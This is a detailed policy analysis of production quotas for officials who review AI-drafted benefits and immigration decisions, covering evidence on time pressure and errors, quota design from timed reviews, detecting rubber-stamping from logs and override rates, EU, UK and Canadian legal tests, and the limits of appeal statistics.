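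Between 2018 and 2020, the agency ordered 109 judges who had fallen behind to schedule more hearings or move delayed cases. It could also stop judges who fell behind from working at home. In April 2022, an agreement limited how many very large files the agency could schedule for a judge in one day without the judge's approval. That October, a new union contract removed scheduling as a condition for working at home.

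By August 2024, the agency had too few cases to fill judges' schedules, so it was not holding them to the expectation. But officials told GAO that 500 to 700 was still reasonable, did not need to be reassessed and could become relevant again if the workload grew. If the agency introduced AI drafts during a future backlog, it could therefore set workloads using a number that nobody has tested against the time a careful review takes.

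### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the quota applies to the attorneys who write the drafts. Before Congress changed the appeals system in 2017, each attorney had to complete 125 cases a year, according to the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), whose Local 17 represents them. The quota rose to 169 in fiscal year 2018 and was 156 from 2021 to 2024. With 1,800 working hours a year, an attorney had about 14 hours per case before the change, under 11 in 2018 and about 11.5 from 2021 to 2024.

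The judges who sign these drafts had no individual quota when GAO asked in 2020, but the attorneys' quota still affects how much time judges have for each decision. In July 2025, the broadcaster Audacy quoted VA Secretary Doug Collins as saying that the Board was issuing nearly 2,550 decisions a week. If the Board still had the 101 judges it had in 2020, each judge would have signed about 25 decisions a week, with less than an hour and a half per decision, including any hearing. With 130 judges, each would have had about an hour and three-quarters per decision. A fast AI drafter could reduce reviewers' time per decision in the same way, even if their own quota stayed the same.

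In 2025, Collins ended the VA's union contracts, and the Board raised its attorneys' quota soon afterwards, according to NOTUS, which did not give the new figure. In March 2026, a federal court issued an injunction that reinstated the contract, but the Board's leaders refused to restore the agreed performance standards for attorneys, according to AFGE Local 17's *Links and Documents for Board Attorneys*. The union filed a grievance, and the VA appealed against the injunction.

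The union commissioned a survey of Board attorneys in June 2026, and more than 300 replied. Action Network's *Veterans Deserve a Thorough Review of Their Appeals*, a campaign page sponsored by the union, reports that 97 percent said the current standards had made factual or legal errors more likely, and 93 percent said they lacked time for a meaningful review. The law requires the Board to consider each appeal afresh. One attorney told NOTUS that colleagues were sending cases back as soon as they found one mistake, without looking for others.

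The union was in a dispute with the Board over these standards, and attorneys who disliked them had more reason to reply to the survey. The survey also asked for opinions about errors rather than counting them. But the Board has roughly 1,000 attorneys, so even if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, about 290 people, or nearly three in ten, would think the quota had made errors more likely.

Opinion also seems to have been more divided before the increase. When attorneys said what quota would be fair in AFGE Local 17's *Survey Question 8 Responses* (2024), some called the existing one fair and others wanted to return to 125 cases. In another 2024 staff survey, many attorneys considered three cases a week unrealistic, according to an analysis that AFGE Local 17 commissioned. The questions differed, so the results don't measure exactly how far opinion moved, but complaints about the quota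 clearly began before 2025.

Quinn Slaven, a VA spokesman, replied that the department's internal measures show accuracy rising. But the published increase is for claims that the Veterans Benefits Administration decided, so it doesn't show whether the Board's attorneys are making more mistakes.

The Board could investigate this by comparing its monthly quality samples from the year before the quota rose with those from the year after, which together could reveal a change of more than about two percentage points. But the quality office counts only errors it considers undebatable, and its auditors would have to read the whole file to notice that an attorney had skipped part of it. A better test would be to have auditors reread a few hundred files from each period without knowing which period they came from.

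### Quotas for immigration judges

In 2018, the Justice Department told immigration judges to complete at least 700 cases a year and to have fewer than 15 percent of their decisions sent back on appeal. A judge who works 1,800 hours a year would have about two and a half hours per case. Workloads were already heavy in 2013, when immigration judges resolved matters for more than 1,000 people each, according to the law review article *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*. Some of those matters would have been much simpler than a full asylum hearing.

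Judges objected to the number and to the way the department counted cases. A judge who heard families could complete several cases in one hearing, while colleagues with other dockets could not. The limit on remands was meant to protect quality, but an error could count toward it only if somebody appealed the decision.

The department suspended the quotas in October 2021. Government Executive's *Biden Admin. Suspends Immigration Judge Quotas, Prompting Similar Requests Elsewhere* quoted an email in which the chief immigration judge promised new measures that would account for judges' workloads and different kinds of dockets. It is unclear what individual targets, if any, the judges have in late 2026.

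### Whether quotas cause errors

Surveys can show that officials feel rushed, but not that rushing causes mistakes. Trends over time can't show this either, because an agency that raises its quota often changes its staff, software and procedures in the same year. The Board of Veterans' Appeals increased its decisions by 62 percent, from 52,661 in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites these figures with scepticism. The attorneys may have become more efficient, or the Board's measure may have missed additional errors.

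The best causal evidence comes from patent examination. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) used the US patent office's practice of giving examiners less time for each application after a promotion, on the theory that experienced people work faster. The time allowed falls by about half between a junior grade and the most senior one.

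Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, the same examiner scrutinised applications less thoroughly and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Because they compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, the result can't be due to careless examiners getting the shortest allowances. Promoted examiners also have more experience and different supervision, but experience should have made them better at finding reasons to refuse.

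A second natural experiment involves people who review other officials' decisions. After 2002, a surge of immigration appeals reached the federal courts of appeals, and most of them went to two courts. In *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), the legal scholar Bert Huang found that these two courts began to overturn fewer lower-court decisions in ordinary civil appeals, which were not part of the surge. The most likely explanation is that the judges deferred more because they had less time.

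Neither study involved benefits claims or AI drafts, but both found that people under time pressure did more of whatever took less effort. Patent examiners granted more applications, because a refusal takes research and argument, and appeal judges left more decisions as they were. The easiest course for an official reviewing an AI draft is to accept it. A tighter quota would therefore probably lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of the AI system's errors. If the system wrongly denies more claims than it wrongly grants, rushed reviewers would do the same.

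When reviewers have no draft, workload pressure could lead to more grants or more denials. One Social Security judge told GAO that pressure for numbers leads to more grants "because they are quicker". Employees at the Veterans Benefits Administration suspect that it leads to more denials. The agency completed nearly 30,000 more claims in the last three months of 2025 than in the same months of 2023 but granted 9,000 fewer, according to internal data that NOTUS obtained. The additional denials were not necessarily wrong, since the mix of claims may have changed.

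The VA already has many of the conditions that might lead reviewers to accept too much AI output. It has lost 2,400 claims processors under the current administration, reinstated mandatory overtime and increased automation. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported that a member of Congress had heard from employees about incorrect output from the claims technology. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told NOTUS that some overburdened staff have an incentive to say, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve." Debus was giving his opinion, and nobody appears to have published a study of how review time affects the share of errors reviewers catch in a benefits agency.

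### The harm from waiting

Spending more time on each case lengthens the wait for everyone behind it, unless the agency hires more people. At the end of fiscal year 2020, more than 418,000 people were waiting for a Social Security disability hearing decision, and the average wait was about a year. GAO found that 1.2 percent of people who appealed a denial between 2008 and 2019 died before receiving a final decision. Between 2014 and 2019, 1.3 percent went bankrupt while waiting. Some of them would have died or gone bankrupt anyway, but a correct decision can come too late to help.

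Suppose 1,000 judges each decide 600 cases a year and get 10 percent wrong. If the agency gives them another half hour per case, each judge decides about 514 cases a year, and the agency issues 86,000 fewer decisions. If the longer review lowers the error rate to 8 percent, about 10,300 people a year get a correct decision instead of a wrong one. Roughly eight people wait longer for each error prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much longer they wait and how serious the errors are. The agency could avoid the delay by hiring about 167 more judges.

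A quick wrong decision may not save the claimant time. A disabled worker who is wrongly denied benefits may wait another year or more for a hearing, if she appeals at all. Staff told NOTUS that when a veteran appeals a denial, the count of waiting days resets to zero, so the VA's backlog looks smaller although the veteran is still waiting. An agency should measure the time from the first application to the last decision on the claim, including appeals.

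Output and quality can also improve together. The VA's backlog of claims older than 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to about 70,000 in August 2026, while its published accuracy rate rose. The VA had hired 7,300 claims processors under the previous administration, and many were finishing their training as the backlog began to fall. The accuracy rate relies on a limited checklist, so the improvement in quality is less certain than the one in speed. But new staff, better training or software that removes duplicate records can save time without making anyone read less carefully.

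An agency could use some of the time that AI drafts save to review them. Social Security, for example, could have decision writers compare each AI draft with the file before the judge sees it. The writers would save less time, but judges might spend less time repairing bad drafts.

### Setting a quota from the time a review takes

An agency should measure how long a careful review takes before it sets reviewers' workloads. The Social Security judges' union commissioned a study of its members' work in 2015, but the study relied on 31 volunteers, and the Social Security Administration never did its own. With AI drafts, an agency can time reviewers while testing whether they catch errors deliberately planted in the drafts.

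Suppose an agency randomly divides its reviewers into three groups and gives them 25, 50 or 100 minutes to review a short file, including reading the evidence. Each group receives 150 deliberately planted errors, mixed in with correct drafts. If the groups catch 40, 70 and 74 percent of the errors, 50 minutes is much better than 25. The difference between 70 and 74 percent could be chance, so the agency has little reason to pay for 100 minutes. It should also count how often reviewers replace a correct draft with a wrong decision.

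The agency then repeats the test with harder files. Suppose long files need 100 minutes and files with evidence in another language need 150. If a reviewer has 1,500 hours a year after meetings, training and leave, the quota follows from the mix of cases:

| Type of file | Share of cases | Careful review | Credit per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 50 min | 1 |
| Long | 30% | 100 min | 2 |
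| Evidence in another language | 10% | 150 min | 3 |
| **Average** | | **75 min** | **1.5** |

A reviewer who spends an average of 75 minutes on each case can complete 1,200 cases a year, worth 1,800 credits. The agency should set the quota in credits, so that a reviewer who received only long files, at two credits each, would have to complete 900. Under a flat quota of 1,200 cases, she would have to rush every one, while a colleague with short files could finish early.

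The Board has used a simple version of this, letting its more experienced attorneys meet their quota by counting the issues they decided instead of whole cases. One attorney praised the arrangement in the union's 2024 survey. Managers proposed to abolish it that year, according to AFGE Local 17's *Performance Standards Changes*. Weights like these need regular checks, because people will prefer any kind of case that earns more credit than the work deserves. Random assignment within each type makes it harder to pick the cases that earn the most credit for the least work.

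The quota should also allow for corrections. If a reviewer can accept a draft in 50 minutes but needs 90 to correct it, equal credit gives him a reason to leave the errors in. Extra credit for every change, however, would reward harmful overrides. The agency could instead subtract the extra time from the reviewer's working hours when it calculates his quota, and audit a random sample of the changes. Social Security has a similar problem with second hearings, because a judge who holds one to obtain missing evidence still gets credit for only one disposition.

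Finally, an agency shouldn't give credit for decisions that auditors later find defective. One Board attorney complained in AFGE Local 17's *Survey Question 11 Responses* (2024) that the quality part of the performance standards "literally counts for nothing". That year, managers proposed that at least 92 percent of an attorney's cases receive a grade of 3 or higher in each four-month period. A threshold like this would give quality some weight, but attorneys would still have to find time for careful work within the same quota.

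Auditors will read only a few of each reviewer's cases, so the agency has to apply this rule cautiously. If they read 24 of a reviewer's 1,200 decisions and find two defective, his true error rate could be from about 1 to 27 percent. The agency could fairly remove credit for those two decisions, but not for 100 on the assumption that the same error rate holds across all 1,200. A second auditor should confirm each defect, and differences of judgement should not count as defects.

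Even this limited rule may be unlawful for Social Security's judges, because federal law exempts administrative law judges from formal performance appraisals. The agency could instead apply the rule to a whole hearing office. If too many of the office's sampled decisions were defective, the agency would expect fewer decisions from the office until the error rate fell.

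## Recognising rubber-stamping in the records

An auditor can use a production quota to work out how much time reviewers had, and the case system's log to estimate how they used it. Rubber-stamping, which means signing a draft without examining it enough to find its errors, leaves traces in the log, but many harmless habits leave similar traces.

### What a system can log

Most case systems record who opened a file and who signed the decision. With a little more logging, an agency can collect the traces in this table. All of them have innocent explanations, and staff can fake most of them.

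| Trace | What it may suggest | Innocent explanation | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft open only briefly | The reviewer did not read it | He read the file earlier or held the hearing himself | Leave drafts open during other work |
| Few evidence pages opened | He relied on the draft's account of the evidence | One document settles the claim | Click through pages without reading |
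| No edits to the reasons | He accepted the text without thought | The draft was good | Change a few words in every draft |
| Low override rate | He accepts wrong outcomes | The AI system is accurate, or his cases are easy | Override a few borderline cases |
| Many decisions signed within minutes | He approved them as a group | He read them during the day and signed them together | Space out the signatures |
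| One reviewer far from the rest | He is careless, or they are | He gets different cases, or it is chance | Stay close to the office average |

Short viewing times are more informative than long ones. A reviewer who had a 300-page file open for 40 seconds can't have read it in that session, so the auditor only has to find out whether he read it in another. If he had it open for 50 minutes, he may have been reading carefully or away from his desk. The system should add up all of a reviewer's sessions on a case and stop the clock when the screen is idle.

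A record of which pages a reviewer opened is most useful once an auditor has found an error. Suppose an AI summary omits a surgeon's report on page 212, and the reviewer signs a denial that the report contradicts. If he never opened page 212, he probably relied on the summary, and a list of the documents it didn't cite might have helped. If he spent two minutes on the page, he may have read the report and misjudged it, which calls for training instead.

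Software can count the words a reviewer changed, but the count can be a poor measure of how much the edits matter. Replacing "claimant" with "applicant" forty times doesn't affect the decision, while inserting one "not" can reverse a finding. Auditors could sample the edits and sort them by whether they concern style, facts, law or outcome.

An agency can find out which log data help identify rubber-stamping by keeping the same logs during its seeded-error tests. Suppose reviewers catch 65 percent of the planted errors when they open the page that contradicts the draft and 10 percent when they don't, but do equally well in short and long sessions. The agency should then track page openings rather than session length. No agency seems to have published a comparison like this, so a time threshold such as five minutes per draft is a guess.

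A threshold would also stop working once staff knew about it, because they would then leave many drafts open for six minutes. It seems better to use the logs to choose files for auditors to read, and to judge reviewers by what the auditors find. The agency still needs a random sample of files, since a reviewer who games the log well will never trigger a check.

The best-known figures on batch signing come from a private health insurer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had refused to pay 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets. The company's system, PXDX, flagged claims whose diagnosis was not on its list for the treatment, and a doctor then signed the refusals. An interview on PBS described doctors signing for 50 patients at a time without opening a file. At 1.2 seconds each, 50 refusals take one minute,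 so the average may be the time spent signing a batch divided by the number of claims in it.

ProPublica noted that Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Cigna also said that automation gave its doctors more time for complex reviews, and that it was refusing payment, not care. The company may be right about the system's purpose. A mismatched code may also leave a doctor little to examine, but in that case the doctor's signature adds no medical judgement to the software's result.

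### What an agreement rate can prove

Regulators have suggested watching for reviewers who nearly always agree with the machine. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). Guidance from ADGM, a financial free zone in Abu Dhabi, recommends logging how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and why, and setting an alert for routine agreement.

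Such an alert is a reasonable way to choose files, but it proves nothing about the reviewer. If the AI system is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99 percent of the time, and a reviewer who agrees only 80 percent of the time may be turning good drafts into wrong decisions.

An override rate does become informative once the agency knows how often the drafts are wrong. Whenever a reviewer corrects a wrong outcome, he overrides the draft, so there can't be more corrections than overrides. As shares of all drafts:

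catch rate × draft error rate ≤ override rate

Dividing both sides by the draft error rate gives an upper limit on the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ draft error rate

Suppose 10 percent of drafts have the wrong outcome and reviewers override 3 percent. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong and reviewers change 30. Even if all 30 changes were right, the catch rate would be only 30 percent, and 70 wrong decisions would go out. If ten of the changes had instead made correct drafts wrong, the catch rate would be 20 percent and 90 wrong decisions would go out, made up of 80 missed errors and 10 new ones.

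The same 3 percent override rate, or 97 percent agreement, is compatible with very good and very bad review:

| Drafts wrong | Drafts overridden | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 100% | 10 |
| 5% | 3% | 60% | 20 |
| 10% | 3% | 30% | 70 |
| 20% | 3% | 15% | 170 |

The limit doesn't help in the first row, because reviewers could have caught all 20 errors and spoiled 10 good drafts, or caught none and spoiled 30.

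This calculation takes little work because the agency can count overrides from its log, and auditors only have to estimate the draft error rate. Suppose they take 300 random drafts, including ones that reviewers rejected, and find 30 with the wrong outcome. The true error rate is probably between 6.6 and 13.4 percent, so the upper limit on the catch rate is probably between 22 and 45 percent. A cautious auditor would report that reviewers catch at most about 45 percent of wrong outcomes.

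When an auditor divides the override rate by the error rate, both must cover the same drafts and the same kind of error. An override changes the outcome, so the error rate can't include missing evidence or weak reasons. For those errors, the auditor should replace the override rate with the share of drafts in which the reviewer changed the facts or reasons.

She should also do the calculation separately for recommended grants and recommended denials. Suppose an AI system recommends 500 of each, gets 50 of each wrong, and reviewers change 45 of the grants but only 5 of the denials. The reviewers could have caught up to 50 percent of all the errors, but at most 10 percent of the wrongful denials.

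### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The program was much simpler than a modern AI system, but it recommended an outcome that a clerk could change. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 15 of the data points came from a computer-based interview. The questions sounded open but had fixed answers, and the one about the main obstacle to finding work had 22. The program put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third, where they had little chance of getting help.

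Clerks changed the program's choice in 0.58 percent of cases, according to the figure usually cited. Nobody seems to have measured how many profiles were wrong, partly because the program scored "employment potential", which is hard to check. If even 5 percent were wrong, clerks corrected at most 12 percent of those.

The low figure doesn't seem to reflect confidence in the program. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent concluded that the system should change. The clerks may have lacked time or feared having to justify a change. Some may also have entered different answers during the interview to get the profile they wanted, and the log would not show this as an override.

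Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the profiling deprived people of a right of appeal, which made uncorrected mistakes hard to fix later. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme in the constitutional court, arguing mainly that parliament should have set out in law which data the program could use. The government later decided to scrap the scheme.

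### When rejecting a recommendation takes more work

A low override rate can also come from the design of the screen. The Home Office's immigration enforcement tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies business rules to recommend what action staff should consider next. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the department disclosed, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. An unsure official therefore saves work by accepting.

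In August 2025 Privacy International, which campaigns on surveillance, complained to the ICO about this tool and a second one. In the group's announcement, a lawyer whose clients were affected said officials sometimes accept the tool's recommendations without giving any reasons.

In response to an earlier ICO inquiry, the Home Office said that the tool only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. This addresses the suspicion that managers demand a certain acceptance rate, but not the complaint that one choice takes more effort than the other.

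Agencies have some reason to make staff explain why they reject a draft, because VA staff sometimes overrode their rating software without a valid reason, and written explanations make bad overrides easier to find. But if staff never explain acceptances, auditors can't tell whether they considered a draft before accepting it. The Home Office could ask for a one-sentence explanation in a random tenth of acceptances, naming the evidence that decided the case, and give staff as long to change an acceptance as to change a rejection. If every acceptance needed an explanation, staff would probably paste in a stock phrase.

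### Differences between reviewers

Comparing reviewers is fair only if they each get enough cases and the cases are similar, preferably because they were randomly assigned. In an office where reviewers override 5 percent of drafts on average, a reviewer who overrides at exactly that rate has a 13 percent chance (0.95⁴⁰) of changing none of 40 drafts. Among 100 such reviewers, about 13 would look like rubber-stampers. With 200 drafts each, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000, so a reviewer who changes none of 200 randomly assigned drafts deserves a closer look.

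A closer look has to go beyond the statistics. When the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), Social Security's internal watchdog, examined differences among judges, it picked the 12 with the highest allowance rates (the share of claims granted) and the 12 with the lowest. It analysed their workloads and interviewed people in the hearing offices, because the rates alone don't explain why a judge grants more claims than others.

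Social Security had much plainer warnings about David Daugherty, the judge in Huntington, West Virginia, whose speed contributed to the agency's later caps on judges' output. In 2010 he decided 1,284 cases and denied four. In the year before he retired, he heard more cases than any other Social Security judge in the country, according to the West Virginia Record's *Daugherty retires amid controversy*.

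In 2013, Senate investigators accused Daugherty of working with a lawyer, Eric Conn, to approve more than 1,800 cases between 2006 and 2010 "in assembly-line fashion", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Judge Accused of Disability Scheme* (2013). Daugherty denied wrongdoing when he retired in 2011, but pleaded guilty in 2017 to taking illegal payments. The SSA Office of the Inspector General said the scheme began in 2004, so managers could have seen his case volume and allowance rate for about seven years before he retired. The agency had a large backlog, which probably made it reluctant to question its most productive judge.

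Daugherty's allowance rate alone could not have proved fraud. The assignment records were stronger evidence, because the agency's policy was to rotate cases among judges and he had assigned himself Conn's. An agency that uses AI drafts should log how each draft reached its reviewer. If reviewers can choose their own files, a low override rate may only mean that a reviewer picks easy cases, or it may be a sign of misconduct.

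### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Rubber-stamping can also make a decision unlawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would usually need the last of these, and further limits apply to using health data and other sensitive information.

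The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave only a broad outline and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is already an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it, because companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step.

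By the same reasoning, an AI system's recommended outcome could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. It is less certain that a court would apply the judgment this way to a benefits agency. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection when one company calculates a score and another uses it without being able to explain it. That gap doesn't arise when an agency runs its own AI system. The Court also didn't set a percentage for "almost all" or address whether an evidence summary could have the same effect as a score.

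A high agreement rate is not enough to identify rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also follow nearly every recommendation. To tell the two apart, an agency needs a record of what the reviewer did in each case.

Uber lacked such a record when it tried to show that people had decided to deactivate drivers' accounts for fraud. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that software flagged the drivers and two employees then decided. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber lost on this point against three of the four drivers in 2023 because it could not show how the employees had influenced the result. In the fourth case, Uber had interviewed the driver first, and the court accepted that a person had probably been involved. Uber had told staff in its written procedures to consider facts beyond the software's output, but this did not prove that they had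 done so.

The financial risk is now large. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a penalty for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about the deactivations. Uber has appealed.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with a new test. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The change took full effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026).

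The Act is more permissive than the EU rule. An organisation may make many significant decisions without a human if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions, and disability and asylum claims contain a lot of it. If a court found that officials had rubber-stamped these decisions, the agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a legal basis for the decision. Ministers can also make regulations specifying that certain cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, so an auditor should check whether any apply.

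Draft guidance gives the test more content. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that the human should:

- review the decision before it takes effect, in a way that can change the outcome
- have the authority to alter it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision

This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part. The guidance was a draft in March 2026. *AdTech 3.0*, an ICO report on advertising dated 13 November 2026, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

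The ICO has already looked for meaningful human involvement in recruitment. Most of the employers it contacted said that their tools only supported human decisions, but its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that these employers could not consistently show this, and that managers often paid little attention to low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's worked example, a manager reads the applications that a tool has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Only the green candidates get a human decision, although the same manager handled both groups.

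Reviewers at benefits agencies might examine recommended grants, which cost money, more closely than recommended denials. An average reading time for all drafts would not show this difference.

A reviewer who meets every criterion may still miss most errors. In the food-assistance experiment, caseworkers could reject wrong suggestions but followed many of them. An agency can therefore pass the legal test even if its reviewers catch few errors.

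### Canadian visa refusals

In disputes over Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications for officers, Canadian courts have mostly examined the reasons for a decision rather than how much of the work a human did. One of Chinook's modules offers ready-made reasons for refusal that an officer can adapt, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant argued that software had produced his refusal. Justice Brown agreed that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but held that a visa officer had made the decision (quoted by BC Injury Law). The court had to determine whether the decision was reasonable on the record.

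The applicants in *Mehrara* (2024) argued that the officer had let the Chinook software limit her discretion, and that the court's record was incomplete because the government does not keep some of what the software produces. The Federal Court of Canada noted that incomplete records have led judges to set aside decisions in other cases. But Justice Battista called the argument about discretion speculative, and held that a case like this was not the right proceeding for obtaining more information about the software. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that the applicants still won because the officer's reasons did not respond adequately to their application.

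Courts can uphold decisions with short reasons. In a later case, the Federal Court of Canada accepted a brief refusal of a work permit because the applicant had given the officer no evidence of the ties to India that he later relied on. Judges have also rejected conjecture about how officers used the tool. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* suggests that judges may be moving towards requiring "clear evidence".

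That standard would be very hard for applicants to meet. If an officer saw a condensed version of the file that left out an important document, the refusal may be unreasonable, but the government doesn't keep the output that would prove the omission. An applicant can usually show only that the reasons don't address the document.

No court or regulator has published a list of records for AI-drafted benefits or asylum decisions. These would probably go a long way towards meeting each test:

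| Test | What the agency should be able to show | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 and SCHUFA | The recommendation did not in practice settle the case | Agreement rates for grants and denials separately; the reviewer's own findings on the main issues; any law that authorises automation |
| UK: 2025 Act and draft guidance | A trained person with authority considered this decision before it took effect | The reviewer's training and powers; times of review and issue; evidence opened; a short note on why the outcome is right |
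| Canada: reasonableness and fairness | The reasons respond to the application, and the court has the full record | The whole application; the tool's output exactly as the officer saw it; which sentences were ready-made |

The agency should keep these records at least until the deadline for an appeal or court challenge has passed, and longer if someone files one. It should also save the version of the screen that reviewers used, since a later redesign could make it impossible to tell which documents they could see.

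## Reading appeals, reversals and remands

Appeal results are attractive to auditors because a judge or senior official has already reviewed the file. The result is often public, and if the judge is independent, nobody can accuse the agency of judging its own work. But people choose which decisions to appeal, so those decisions are far from a random sample. If an appeal body reverses half of the denials it hears, an auditor can't conclude that half of all the agency's denials are wrong.

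No agency appears to have published separate appeal results for AI-drafted decisions. The figures here come from ordinary disability and immigration decisions, most of which people drafted.

### Who appeals, and when

People who win rarely appeal. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* points out that Social Security can't take its own judges' grants to court, so claimants pick every case that the courts see. In 2013, the agency's judges decided 629,337 claims, and claimants took 18,779 decisions to court, about 3 percent. This selection may also affect the standard that courts apply, because a federal judge who never sees granted claims may mistake a fairly weak claim for a strong one.

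Losing claimants also differ in how easily they can appeal. The U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims' *Annual Reports* show that in fiscal year 2008, 64 percent of appellants had no representative when they filed, compared with 24 percent when their cases closed. The court ended a fifth of its cases that year on procedural grounds, including 265 in which the appellant had defaulted. A remand rate depends on whether such cases are counted. For example, a court that remands 80 percent of the cases it decides on their merits, but ends a fifth of all its cases on procedural grounds, remands only 64 percent overall.

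Detention can distort the results further. Suppose two immigration judges each wrongly refuse 30 people. One gives people time to find lawyers, and 24 of the 30 appeal and win. The other rules quickly on people in detention, most of whom have no lawyer and would stay locked up during an appeal, and only three of the 30 appeal and win. An auditor who counted reversals would think the second judge far more careful, although both made the same number of errors.

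New evidence causes a different problem. If the warehouse worker's back gets worse after her denial, a judge may grant her claim a year later because of a new scan, even though the denial was right on the evidence available then. Bradley Hennings, a veterans' lawyer and former Board judge, reports that in fiscal year 2025 the VA granted about 48 percent of claims that veterans renewed with new evidence, but 24 percent of those that a more senior employee reviewed without new evidence (Hennings (2026), in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*). Veterans choose between the two routes, so new evidence may not explain the whole difference. Some of the new evidence may also be evidence that the VA should have collected itself.

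New evidence seems to matter less at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board granted, at least in part, 34 percent of appeals on the route that allows neither new evidence nor a hearing. The figure was 41 percent with new evidence and 40 percent on the hearing route, which Hennings thinks attracts stronger cases.

Appeal results also arrive late. Stichman (2025), co-founder of a group that gives veterans legal help, reported in his testimony, *Statement for the Record of Bart Stichman*, that the average wait at the Board was 506 days on its fastest route and 927 days on the hearing route. An agency might update an AI system several times before learning how one version's decisions fared on appeal. The first results could also mislead, because the cases that finish early may be the ones in which the agency quickly admitted a mistake.

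In an administrative review, Britain's Home Office internally checks a visa refusal or certain other immigration decisions for caseworking errors. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026), published in June 2026, gives the views of David Bolt, Tuckett's predecessor as chief inspector of immigration. Inspectors had heard the suggestion that the overturn rate showed how good the original decisions were. Bolt accepted this only if the reviews are quality-assured and dissatisfied applicants regard them as "an efficient and effective remedy".

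The British process fails the second condition. The Home Office abandoned its 28-day standard in 2021 and now warns that a review can take 12 months or more. If an applicant gives up waiting and applies again, the department treats the review as withdrawn, so a faulty refusal may never count as overturned. A reviewer can also uphold a refusal for different reasons, so the overturn rate doesn't show when the first official's reasons were wrong.

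### What ten reversals in 100 denials can show

Suppose an agency denies 100 claims, 20 of the claimants appeal, and the appeal body reverses 10 of the denials. If the appeal body is always right, 10 of the appealed denials were wrong and 10 were right. Nobody has checked the other 80, which could all be right or all be wrong:

lowest possible number of wrong denials = reversals = 10

highest possible number = reversals + unappealed denials = 10 + 80 = 90

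The 50 percent reversal rate would match the true error rate only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. That is possible, but nothing in the appeal data supports it.

Remands widen the range. If the appeal body reverses four denials, remands 12 and upholds four, the number of wrong denials could be from four to 96, because the remanded denials, like those never appealed, could be right or wrong. The agency can narrow the range somewhat by following the 12 cases to their final decisions and checking whether any new grants relied on new evidence. Grants need a separate check. If the agency also granted 100 claims and nobody could appeal them, the original example would allow 10 to 190 wrong decisions out of 200.

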